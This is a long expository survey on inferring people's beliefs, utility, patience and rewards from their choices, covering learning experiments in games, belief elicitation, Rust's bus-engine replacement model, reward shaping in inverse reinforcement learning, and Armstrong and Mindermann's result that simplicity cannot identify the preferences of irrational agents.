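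The selection of learners may also partly explain why people seem to judge the unchosen action by its latest payoff. Xie kept students who reacted to the opponent's last move, and that move determines what the other action would have paid. A student who adjusted slowly to the opponent's average behaviour over 50 rounds might have failed this test. Fitting the model to all 864 students, with a separate type for those who never respond, would show how much the selection affects this result.

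*Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) is the published version of the paper. It emphasizes the constant more and replaces the Bonn data with data from a coordination experiment that Feri and co-authors published in 2010. The weights of 2.60 and 3.17 come from the 2019 version.

Xie's method also relies on the softmax rule, because it infers utilities from the log-odds of choices. If choice frequencies depend on attractions in some other way, the error can appear as curvature in utility. For example, if students occasionally pressed the wrong key, they would not always choose an action even when it was far more attractive, and the model could fit this by assigning too little utility to large payoffs. Economists who later studied matching pennies without assuming a particular form of noise found strong evidence against the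 softmax rule. They assumed that players were in equilibrium rather than learning, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it gives a reason to doubt that the curvature comes only from utility.

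## Games in which players also state beliefs or reveal what they look at

To separate utility from learning with choices alone, Xie had to assume that players are all alike and follow the softmax rule. An experimenter can rely on fewer assumptions by recording something besides choices. Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people what they expect instead of inferring it.

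As with the urns, someone who shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies may be acting consistently on a weak belief about the opponent or erratically on a strong one. If the player truthfully reports the belief, the observer can work out the choice sensitivity β. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) restate Manski's point for learning models: beliefs inferred from choices depend on an assumed learning rule, so they can't provide a strong test of that rule.

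### Paying players to state their beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game similar to matching pennies for 60 rounds, each against the same opponent. Before each round, the students wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose each of two colours. If a student had given probability r to the colour the opponent then chose, the payment in cents was

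10 × (1 − (1 − r)²)

A student who was certain and right earned 10 cents, one who said 50% earned 7.5 cents, and one who was certain and wrong earned nothing. Nyarko and Schotter kept these payments small compared with earnings from the game, which averaged about $15, because otherwise two players might have earned more by making themselves predictable than by playing well.

Standard belief-learning models assume that players predict an opponent's next move from the average of past moves, or from the last move alone. Predictions based on the average soon settle down, but the beliefs players stated kept swinging from round to round. The stated beliefs differed from these predictions by a mean of about 25 percentage points, compared with 33 for two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100%.

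The table compares how well each set of beliefs explains the students' choices. A best response is the colour that pays more on average given the belief. Choosing at random would produce a best response half the time. The last column is the geometric mean of the probability that a fitted softmax rule gives to the colour the student chose.

| Beliefs used | Choices that were best responses | Estimated β | Probability given to actual choice |
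|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the student | 76% | 0.57 | 54.0% |
| Average of all past moves | 55% | 0.30 | 50.5% |
| Last move only | 56% | 0.09 | 50.4% |

With either assumed learning rule, the model predicts hardly better than a coin toss. The estimated choice sensitivity also falls, by 47% when beliefs are assumed to follow the average of past moves and by 84% when they are assumed to follow only the last move. Students who acted fairly consistently on their own beliefs therefore look erratic to an observer who assumes the wrong beliefs.

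The estimate of memory also depends on whether it is fitted to stated beliefs or to choices. Nyarko and Schotter fitted a rule in which each past move counts γ times as much as the one after it (here γ is a memory weight, not a discount factor). When they fitted the rule to stated beliefs, γ was usually near 1, so old moves counted about as much as recent ones. When they fitted it to choices, as researchers normally must, the average γ across students was near 0, which would mean that only the last move mattered. But the rule described the stated beliefs poorly even with the best-fitting γ, so neither estimate describes well how these students learned.

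In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter report that a model that uses players' stated beliefs also predicts choices far better than reinforcement learning or Camerer and Ho's mixed model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the stated-belief model gets new information from the player before every choice, while the others use only the history of play.

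Some students may also have chosen a colour first and then reported a belief that justified it. Stated beliefs would then match choices well without causing them. The students earned $4.26 for their reports and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the average of past moves, so their beliefs were slightly less accurate than that average under the payment rule. Nyarko and Schotter show that the students weren't following the average and justifying their choices afterwards, but this doesn't rule out that they chose in some other way and then justified those choices.

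### Does asking change how people play?

Nyarko and Schotter ran the same game with 26 students who were never asked for their beliefs, and concluded that asking made little difference. But in the model with an estimated memory weight, their test for any change in the decision rule rejects equality at the 5% level (p = 0.0145), although they report that it does not.

Rutström and Wilcox designed an experiment with a better chance of detecting an effect. They first simulated belief learners and reinforcement learners in several games. In ordinary matching pennies, a standard test on 40 pairs of players could not distinguish the two, for the reason Ichimura and Bracht gave. In a lopsided version, the same test detected the difference in the row player's later choices 85% of the time. The payoffs in the lopsided game, in units of 20 cents, are as follows, with the row player's first.

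| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A row player who only wants money should choose Up unless they think the chance of Left is below 5%. Each pair played 36 rounds. In 40 pairs, players made no predictions. In 46 pairs, players guessed their partner's next move but weren't paid for their guesses. In another 46, they stated a probability and earned up to 10 cents under Nyarko and Schotter's payment rule.

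Paying players for their stated beliefs changed how often row players chose Up in the first 12 rounds (p = 0.04 or 0.055, depending on the test). It had no significant effect on row players in the last 12 rounds, or at any stage on column players, who could win only 20 cents with either move. Asking for beliefs without paying for them had no significant effect either.

| Row players | Not asked | Paid for beliefs |
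|---|---|---|
| Initial belief in Left, inferred from choices | 89% | 45% |
| Partners who did choose Left in round 1 | 40% | 35% |
| Rounds of experience the initial belief is worth | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Average choice sensitivity β | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The inferred beliefs of the players who were asked to state theirs are much more realistic. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the $3.80 prize attracts people to Up more or less automatically, and that having to state a probability makes them consider what the partner will do. If so, players may never have held the inferred 89% belief. The model treats money as utility, so it can explain an early attraction to the big prize only by raising the belief that the partner will choose Left.

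*Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs* (2009) proposes that being asked for beliefs may substitute for experience, which would explain why the effect of asking fades. Nyarko and Schotter's payoffs ranged only from 2 to 6 points, so the questions had less of a pull toward high payoffs to counteract. Researchers should therefore be most wary of asking for beliefs when one option has a conspicuous prize and the early rounds matter.

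Stated beliefs also predicted choices less well here than in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment. Their average rank correlation with choosing Up was 0.21, compared with 0.29 for beliefs inferred by a flexible learning model. The gap is significant on some tests but not others, so the result is some evidence that stated beliefs don't always predict choices better than inferred ones, but weaker evidence that they predict worse. Rutström and Wilcox think people may not have direct access to the beliefs that drive their choices. Someone who feels inclined towards Up may have to guess why when asked for a probability, much as an outside observer would.

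### Utility returns through the payment

The payment for a stated belief is itself a bet, so the answer depends on utility as well as belief. Suppose a player thinks an event is 80% likely and reports r. The average payment in cents is

10 × (0.8 × (1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × (1 − r²))

which is highest at r = 0.8. Now suppose the player values each payment at its square root. The best report falls to about 74%, because moving towards 50% raises the payment in the worse case. A risk-neutral player who believes 74% gives the same answer. The observer has asked for a belief in order to separate it from utility, and has received a mixture of the two.

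A player's stake in the game can also distort the beliefs they state. In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, a row player who plans to choose Up will win $3.80 if the partner chooses Left and nothing otherwise. If that player is risk-averse, a few extra cents are worth more to them after Right, so they have a reason to overstate the chance of Right as insurance. The husband's bets raise the same problem, because a dollar is worth different amounts in different states.

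Rutström and Wilcox expect risk aversion to matter little when only 10 cents is at stake, and Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign that students shifted their reports to 50%. But small stakes also give people little reason to be careful. Under this rule, a risk-neutral player loses 10 × (r − b)² cents on average by reporting r instead of the true belief b, so reporting 70% instead of 80% costs a tenth of a cent.

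The usual remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. A player who reports r wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The only outcomes are the prize or nothing, so anyone who prefers the prize will want the highest total chance of winning it. They get that by reporting their true belief, however curved their utility is. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, credit Edi Karni (2009) and Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui (2013) with payment rules that work whatever a person's attitude to risk.

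This argument assumes that people treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Someone who overvalues small chances of a gain, as in prospect theory, could still misreport a belief. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had used the same idea in 1979 to pay players for the outcomes of games. There is some evidence that it can fail. Jack Ochs paid players this way in an experiment published in 1995, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey concluded in 2003 that it had not made the players' utility linear. But their method infers utility by assuming that players' beliefs are correct on average, so biased beliefs could have produced the same result.

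### What players choose to find out

Different learning rules require different information. A reinforcement learner needs only their own past payoffs, while someone who responds to other people's moves has to know what those moves were. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2017), in *Learning in Network Games*, used this to identify learning rules. In each of 20 rounds, eight players in a network each chose one of four actions and earned the average payoff from games against their direct neighbours. They saw nothing about earlier rounds unless they bought information on past actions or payoffs, at a little over one euro cent per piece. The price was necessary because in a version with free information, people requested almost everything almost every time, so their requests couldn't be used to identify their learning rules.

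Kovářík and colleagues then estimated what share of people followed each of four rules. They did this once from choices alone and once from choices and requests together, dropping any rule whose supposed followers bought the information it needs in less than 10% of rounds. The table shows the results for 40 people arranged in rings.

| Rule | Information needed | Share, choices alone | Share, choices and requests |
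|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Own past payoffs | 21% | 57% |
| Imitate the most successful action nearby | Neighbours' actions and payoffs | 8% | Dropped |
| Best response to neighbours' last actions | Neighbours' actions | 42% | 43% |
| Best response to neighbours' predicted next actions | Also the actions of neighbours' neighbours | 30% | Dropped |

Based on choices alone, nearly a third of these people were classified as looking a step ahead. Most of them could not have been doing this, because players across the experiment bought information about their neighbours' neighbours only 10 to 15% of the time. In another network, 53% of people were classified as imitators based on their choices, although players rarely looked at their neighbours' payoffs. The estimated error rate for this group was 87%, which means they were choosing almost at random. People seem to have been classified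 as imitators when the model's other rules did not explain their choices.

Adding the requests doesn't entirely solve this problem. When Kovářík and colleagues showed players the ring from the start, they classed 49% of them as responding to their neighbours' last actions, but these players bought the information needed for that rule only about 10% of the time. The requests are good evidence against imitation and forward-looking play in this game, but weaker evidence that everyone else followed one of the two remaining rules.

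Players may also request information they don't use, for example by looking up their own payoffs out of curiosity. Kovářík and colleagues answer that the estimates favour a rule only if people who buy the information it requires also tend to make the choices it predicts. Charging for information might also change behaviour, but they found no significant difference in choices between players who had to buy information and players who got all of it free.

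Eye tracking records what people look at without penalising them for looking, but the data are noisier because people's eyes also rest on things they don't use. Kovářík and colleagues cite an experiment by Knoepfle and co-authors in which players' eye movements suggested that they were thinking ahead, but their choices fitted simpler learning rules better.

Hu, Kayaba and Shum use eye movements to recover a learning rule without assuming its form. Their method assumes that people look longer at the option they think is better, so gaze gives a second, imperfect reading of the belief behind each choice. Comparing the readings before and after a reward shows how far the belief moved. But if people also look longer at options they simply like, utility will again be mistaken for belief.

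### Changing only the opponent's payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie separate beliefs from utility without asking players what they believe or tracking their eyes. The experimenter keeps one player's payoffs the same across several games and changes the opponent's. If the player behaves differently, it must be because they expect the opponent to act differently.

With two actions and the softmax rule, the player's log-odds S of choosing action 1 are

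S = k + cB

where B is the belief that the opponent will choose action 1. The numbers k and c depend on choice sensitivity and on the utility of the player's own payoffs, so they are the same in every game. With three games, both cancel:

(S₃ − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁) = (B₃ − B₁) / (B₂ − B₁)

We can compute the left side from the player's choices. If beliefs are correct on average, we can compute the right side from how often opponents actually choose action 1, and the two sides should be equal for any utility function.

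Aguirregabiria and Xie applied this to three versions of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, with 25 people in each role. In all three, the column player earned 80 cents if the two actions differed and 40 cents if they matched. The versions differed only in the row player's payment when both players chose action 0.

| Row player's payment | Row players choosing 1 | Column players choosing 1 |
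|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 52% | 52% |
| 320 cents | 4% | 84% |
| 44 cents | 92% | 20% |

The left side is −0.93, based on the column players' choices, and the right side is −0.83, based on the row players' actual behaviour. Aguirregabiria and Xie found no evidence of biased beliefs. But with so few people, the first figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the test would detect only a very large bias.

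The test alone doesn't reveal the beliefs. To recover them, the researcher normally has to assume that beliefs are correct in two of the games, but one is enough here because the column player's payoffs are symmetric. For example, if column players' belief of 4% in the second game was correct, their choices in the third imply a belief of 88%, compared with a true figure of 92%.

The method also requires that the player's behaviour change between games, and that the random part of utility not depend on the payoffs in a way the researcher doesn't know. The researcher has to know the distribution of this randomness, although Aguirregabiria and Xie show how to estimate it by adding a private bonus for one action and varying its size at random. Players must also care only about their own payoffs. If a column player resents the row player's chance of winning 320 cents, changing that payment changes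 the column player's utility too.

The second application had more data and found biased beliefs. In an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, people chose between a safe amount and €15 that they would receive only if enough others also took the risk. Changing how many others were needed changed people's beliefs but not the amounts at stake. The table shows the results for groups of seven and a safe amount of €3.

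| Others who must take the risk | People taking the risk | Estimated belief in success | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 27% | 7% |
| Two thirds | 71% | 36% | 77% |
| One third | 83% | 56% | 99.9% |

People seem to have been too hopeful when success was difficult and too doubtful when it was easy. The last row may also reflect people who took the €3 carelessly or would always take a safe amount, since the model can only represent those choices as doubt about the others.

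Errors in the assumed beliefs can also distort the estimated utility function. Aguirregabiria and Xie estimated a function that was convex for small amounts and concave for larger ones, but at €13.50 it violated the requirement that utility increase with money. They take this as a sign that players' beliefs were incorrect in the games where the estimation assumed they were correct.

The published version, *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (2021), gives conditions for recovering each person's utility and beliefs without restricting how people differ. A later extension, *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors*, assumes no particular form for the payoff function or the distribution of private information.

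The same ratio provides a check on stated beliefs. If a player reports beliefs in three such games and acts on them, the reports should satisfy the equation when substituted for B₁, B₂ and B₃. A mismatch would show that the reports differ from the beliefs behind the choices, or that one of the method's other conditions fails. But a match would not prove the reports accurate, because the ratio stays the same if all three reports are shrunk towards 50% by the same proportion.

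## Decisions over time: rewards, patience and expectations

Many choices change the situation a person will face later. Someone who puts off a repair saves money now but may pay more next year. An observer who sees only the decision to wait could attribute it to a high repair bill, impatience or optimism about how long the old part will last.

Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice models. A classic one describes Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or install a rebuilt one for about $8,000. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) analysed ten years of his records, with 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses. Across the whole fleet, the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300, so Zurcher was not following a fixed mileage limit.

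### Present reward and future value

Call a bus's mileage the state s, and keeping or replacing its engine the action a. The reward r(s, a) is the utility of taking that action in that state, which here is minus the month's costs. The discount factor γ is the weight the person gives to utility one period later relative to utility now. With choice sensitivity fixed at 1, the probability of an action is

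P(a | s) = exp( r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) )

Here s′ is next month's state, and V(s′) is the value of being in it, counting everything that follows. E[V(s′)] is its average over the states Zurcher thinks the action might lead to. Subtracting V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any given rewards, γ and expectations, only one set of values V makes them add up to 1 in every state.

This is the softmax rule again. The log-odds of replacing an engine equal the difference in this month's reward between replacing and keeping it, plus γ times the difference in expected future value.

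Rust assumes that Zurcher always took the better option but knew things an economist could not see, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that people like to vary their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the two assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities.

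### Patience or running costs

Rust had no data on how running costs rose with mileage, so he inferred them from Zurcher's choices. He did this with γ = 0, as if Zurcher cared only about the current month, and with γ = 0.9999, as if next month mattered almost as much as this one. The table shows how well each version fits (closer to zero is better) for different assumptions about the shape of the cost curve.

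| Running costs as a function of mileage | Log-likelihood, γ = 0.9999 | Log-likelihood, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape | −261.6 | −261.6 |

With a linear cost curve, the far-sighted version fits significantly better than the short-sighted one (p ≈ 0.0004). Ferrall (2023) corrected some discrepancies in the data and found essentially the same p-values. But with a cubic curve the short-sighted version fits slightly better, and if costs can take any value in each of 90 mileage bands, the two fit equally well. Rust could not reject any of these shapes. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

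The assumed γ also greatly affects the estimated costs. If one scales the straight-line estimates so that a replacement costs the actual average of $8,062, each extra 5,000 miles adds about $2 to monthly running costs in the far-sighted version and about $78 in the short-sighted one. The short-sighted figure is higher because a manager who ignores the future would spend $8,062 only to avoid very high costs in the current month.

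### Three numbers for 22 unknowns

Suppose there are three states and two actions. The choices give three numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. Rawat and Rust count 22 unknowns: the discount factor, three rewards (after fixing one in each state) and 18 probabilities that describe what the person expects to follow each action in each state. The count is 19 if all six rewards are unknown and one allows for the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

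Even an observer who knew γ and the person's expectations would still have six unknown rewards and only three numbers. One solution is always available. Take the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward:

r(s, a) = log P(a | s)

If V is zero in every state, the formula returns exactly the observed probabilities. These add up to 1, so V = 0 is the right set of values. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, whatever γ is and whatever the person expects. It describes someone who finds every state equally good and so has no reason to plan.

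### Reward shaping

From any reward that fits, an observer can construct endless others. Choose a number h(s) for each state and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The reward r_h subtracts h(s) in the current state and adds the expected value of h(s′), discounted by γ, for the next one. The next period's reward then subtracts h(s′), so over time everything cancels except the first h(s), which no choice can affect. In the formula, replacing r by r_h and V by V − h leaves every choice probability unchanged.

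Machine learning researchers call this reward shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for given γ and expectations, no other rewards fit the behaviour, so the observer is missing exactly one number per state.

A smaller version of the bus problem shows how different these rewards can be. Suppose an engine is either new or worn. Next year's engine is new if the manager replaces this year's, and worn otherwise. With γ = 0.9, each of the three managers in the table replaces a worn engine 50% of the time and a new one 1.8% of the time.

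| Reward for | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a new engine | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Replacing a new engine | −7 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| Keeping a worn engine | −4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Replacing a worn engine | −7 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

Manager A finds replacement expensive but wants to avoid the running costs of a worn engine. Manager B has the log-probability reward. Manager C doesn't mind running a worn engine and mildly enjoys replacing it.

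Now suppose the workshop's standards slip, all three managers know it, and a rebuilt engine is no better than a worn one by the following year. Replacing a worn engine no longer improves the future, so only the present rewards matter. Manager A now replaces worn engines in 5% of years, B still in 50% and C in 65%. The payments in r_h cancelled only because they matched the old chances of moving from one state to another. When those chances change, the payments leave a remainder that differs between actions.

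Rawat and Rust describe a robotics case reported by Fu and co-authors in 2018. A simulated four-legged robot had learned from a reward that depended on how its body originally moved, and it failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. When they used a method designed to separate the reward from the shaping terms, the robot learned a new way to crawl.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and co-authors (2021) showing that some important kinds of prediction do not depend on which of the fitting rewards is correct. For example, if a subsidy gives the manager one extra unit of utility for every replacement, and engines wear as before, A, B and C all replace worn engines in 66% of years. Adding the same amount to r and r_h leaves them differing only by shaping, so they still imply the same choices. But the observer can't predict the effect of a 10% rise in the cost of replacement,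 because that depends on how large the cost was, and for Manager C replacing a worn engine isn't a cost at all.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Economists usually assume that people have correct expectations, which they call rational expectations. The researcher can then measure how often each action leads to each state and assume that the person knew these frequencies. Rust argued that Zurcher's more than 20 years of experience had given him plenty of time to learn them.

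If the observer wrongly assumes that a manager's expectations are correct, the inferred rewards will be wrong. Suppose replacement costs a fourth manager 5.5 units instead of A's 7, but this manager wrongly believes that half of all rebuilt engines are no better than worn ones. The manager makes exactly the same choices as A, much as a different belief and a different value of money produced the same bets on a wife's survival. An observer who assumes correct expectations will estimate the cost at 7 and predict that showing the manager the engines' true record will have no effect. In fact, the manager would start replacing worn engines in 73% of years.

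Researchers also often assume a value for γ, and in Rust's data the choice of value could change the estimated running costs more than thirtyfold. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) shows how to learn γ from choices instead. The researcher needs something that changes the person's future utility but not their present utility. For example, a company might have two equally worn buses and plan to sell one next month. Keeping or replacing the engine costs the same for both buses today, but a new engine has time to recoup its cost only in the bus the company keeps. If the manager treats the two buses alike, γ must be zero, and a large difference suggests that the manager cares about the future.

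Abbring and Daljord prove that each comparison of this kind, combined with correct expectations, gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, because γ also affects how much a good engine is worth in later months. If the bus due for sale is also cheaper to run, the researcher will mistake some of that difference for patience.

Even when the discount factor γ and expectations are known, the rewards are not identified. Researchers usually assume that one action in each state has a known reward, often zero, which supplies the one missing number per state. Setting one option's reward to zero is a harmless normalisation in a single choice, but in a decision over time, setting the same action's reward to zero in every state assumes that the action is equally rewarding in all of them.

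An observer who watches Manager A and assumes that keeping an engine always has a reward of zero will infer Manager C's rewards. This assumption rules out the running costs of a worn engine, so the observer must conclude that A replaces engines because replacing them is pleasant. The inferred rewards fit A's behaviour perfectly, but the prediction for the failing workshop is 65% instead of 5%.

The assumption is more credible when the person can leave. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story.

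### A second environment

An observer who can watch the same person in two environments may not need an action whose reward is already known. For example, only Manager A's rewards predict a fall from 50% to 5% after the workshop's decline. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which never affects choices. Observing two people with the same rewards but different, known discount factors can serve the same purpose.

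*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails to identify the rewards if shaping them one way in the first environment and another way in the second can give the same result. This happens, for instance, if the person's actions don't affect which state comes next. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can have large effects when the equations from the two environments are nearly redundant, which leaves the rewards only weakly identified.

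The theorem requires that the person's rewards stay the same and that the person has fully adapted to each environment. A manager who hasn't yet noticed the workshop's decline will keep replacing half the worn engines, and the observer will conclude that the rewards are B's.

### Tennis players with a known reward

In some settings the researcher can reasonably assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* for professional players, who choose whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The reward is 1 for winning the service game (the series of points in which one player serves) and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely each serve is to land in and, if it does, to win the point.

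These chances can depend on the score and on the direction of previous serves, which gives 324 states. Estimating every serving probability and every chance of success separately would take 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. That is far too many for the data, so Anderson and colleagues used a simpler model with 44 parameters.

If both players chose optimally, every serve direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this for most of the elite players they studied. By always choosing the best direction, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic didn't adapt. Small advantages on each point add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games.

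To find out why players fell short, Anderson and colleagues estimated the beliefs that would explain the players' serves under each of three assumptions about how far ahead players plan.

| The server tries to win | Result |
|---|---|
| The current serve | Usually rejected, because players serve differently on first and second serves |
| The current point | Best fit in most cases |
| The whole game | Nearly always rejected, because it implies beliefs that are too pessimistic |

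The inferred beliefs therefore depend on the assumed planning horizon, just as Zurcher's inferred costs depended on γ. In the best-fitting version, the players respond almost optimally to mistaken beliefs. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from players misjudging their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than from poor planning.

This is a reason to be cautious about assuming correct expectations, since these players have years of practice and strong incentives. But earlier studies, including one from 2023 with nearly 500,000 serves, had found equal success rates across directions. Anderson and colleagues argue that those tests were weaker because they treated each point as a separate game. Their conclusion about beliefs depends on the assumed reward. If a player avoids a successful serve because it strains his shoulder, the model will attribute this to a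 mistaken belief that the serve is less effective.

### Does assuming correct expectations distort patience?

*How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?* (Houser and Winter, 2002) tested the usual assumption in a laboratory. In the experiment, 68 students at the University of Arizona searched for an item worth 100 tokens to them. Each search cost one token and revealed a price, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Half the offers paid out the same day and half after 14 days. Each student played ten games, and one game, chosen at random, paid a dollar per token.

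The experimenters set the rewards and told participants the odds, so only patience and the decision rule were unknown. Houser and Winter first assumed that everyone correctly worked out the value of searching further and stopped at the best moment. They then assumed that each person followed one of 26 rules, most of them simple, such as accepting any offer that left a profit above a certain level.

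A simple rule matched up to 96% of all choices, compared with 88% for optimal search. But the average estimated discount factor over two weeks did not differ significantly between optimal search (0.65) and the more flexible approach (0.70; p = 0.26). The published version, Houser and Winter (2004), also concludes that assuming correct expectations does not distort the estimated distribution of patience. However, the sample was small, and the result is compatible with a distortion of up to about 0.14.

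Both averages imply strong impatience, since someone with a factor of 0.65 would give up $10 in two weeks for $6.50 today. Houser and Winter assumed that people did not mind risk, and they note that the estimates are probably too low if this was wrong. Risk-averse people stop searching early, which would appear as impatience in the model.

The assumption affected individual estimates much more. The estimate changed for 56 of the 68 people, rising by an average of 0.30 for 29 of them and falling by an average of 0.19 for the other 27. One person's rose from 0 to 0.75. Estimates from the flexible approach also correlated weakly (0.18) with scores on a questionnaire about how much people consider the future, while those from optimal search had almost no correlation (0.03). A researcher might therefore safely assume optimal search in a task like this to estimate a group's average patience, but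 should not do so to compare individuals.

The design probably helped keep the averages close. Participants stopped searching sooner than patient, optimal searchers would, and under a model of optimal search, only impatience can explain this. But they also accepted a delayed payment in 309 of 680 games, often with an immediate one available, which very impatient people would not do. These choices between money now and money later limited the possible error in the estimate of γ. Zurcher's records contain no such choices, so a false assumption about how he planned could have distorted his estimated patience much more.

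## Inferring goals when the person's biases are unknown

The observer in the bus example knew how the managers turned rewards into choices, which an observer of real people usually doesn't. People put things off, misjudge risks and underestimate how long a job will take, and these errors don't average out the way random noise does. An observer who doesn't know which errors a person makes has to infer both the errors and the goals from the same behaviour.

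Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether this is possible. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns reward into behaviour, so it includes the person's beliefs, foresight, habits and mistakes. Together the two produce the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation:

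p(R) = π

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner produces π from every reward function, including R. So an observer who knows exactly what a person does in every situation, but assumes nothing about the planner, can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a bus manager always keeps a new engine and always replaces a worn one. Manager A from the previous section would do this if A never made mistakes. The table shows A's rewards and three others that fit this behaviour equally well.

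| Planner | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted: picks the best plan, with γ = 0.9 | 0 | −7 | −4 | −7 |
| Indifferent: acts this way whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Anyone can construct the last three explanations without understanding the manager. The greedy one gives a reward of 1 to whatever the manager does and 0 to everything else, and the anti-greedy one reverses both the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate.

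All four predict the same behaviour, but they have different implications for someone who wants to help. The far-sighted manager would benefit from cheaper engines. Nothing can help or harm the indifferent one, and the greedy one already has the highest possible reward. The anti-greedy manager gets the worst result every time, so a helpful assistant would replace the new engines and keep the worn ones.

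### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not rule out the degenerate explanations, because they are among the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

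Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so any explanation that fits must contain the policy and cannot be much shorter than it. The degenerate explanations are hardly any longer. The greedy one adds only an instruction to reward whatever the policy does and a rule for picking the action with the highest reward. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also takes very little code, so every sensible explanation has an almost equally simple counterpart in which the person wants the exact opposite.

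Armstrong and Mindermann prove these points for programming languages in which such basic operations are short. They also conjecture, with informal support, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify each bias in detail, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate. It also has to settle which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In an experiment Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published in 1974, people gave different answers about which choice between particular gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

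The proofs are enough to show that simplicity doesn't reliably identify the true explanation. The conjecture is needed only for the stronger claim that simplicity favours false ones. However, the proofs don't account for differences in length up to some fixed number of bits. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Simplicity might therefore strongly favour one explanation, but which one could depend on the programming language.

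Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if the measure includes the program's running time.

### Why more environments are not enough

In the previous section, the observer could identify Manager A's rewards by using a second environment, but only because the observer knew the decision rule. Suppose again that the workshop's standards slip, so that a rebuilt engine is no better than a worn one by the following year. The far-sighted manager now keeps every engine. If the observer requires the rewards to be the same in both environments, the greedy explanation fails, because it predicts that the manager will go on replacing worn engines.

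The other two kinds of degenerate explanation still fit the behaviour. An indifferent planner can produce one policy before the decline and another after it. Someone with the opposite of Manager A's rewards who always picks the worst plan will behave exactly like Manager A in every environment, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R.

### Asking people, and judging their mistakes

An observer can use what people say as evidence of what they want only by assuming that they usually know what they want and describe it honestly. Under this assumption, if the manager complains about repair bills, the anti-greedy explanation looks absurd. Without it, the complaint is just another piece of behaviour to explain, and a planner that always picks the worst option could produce misleading complaints too.

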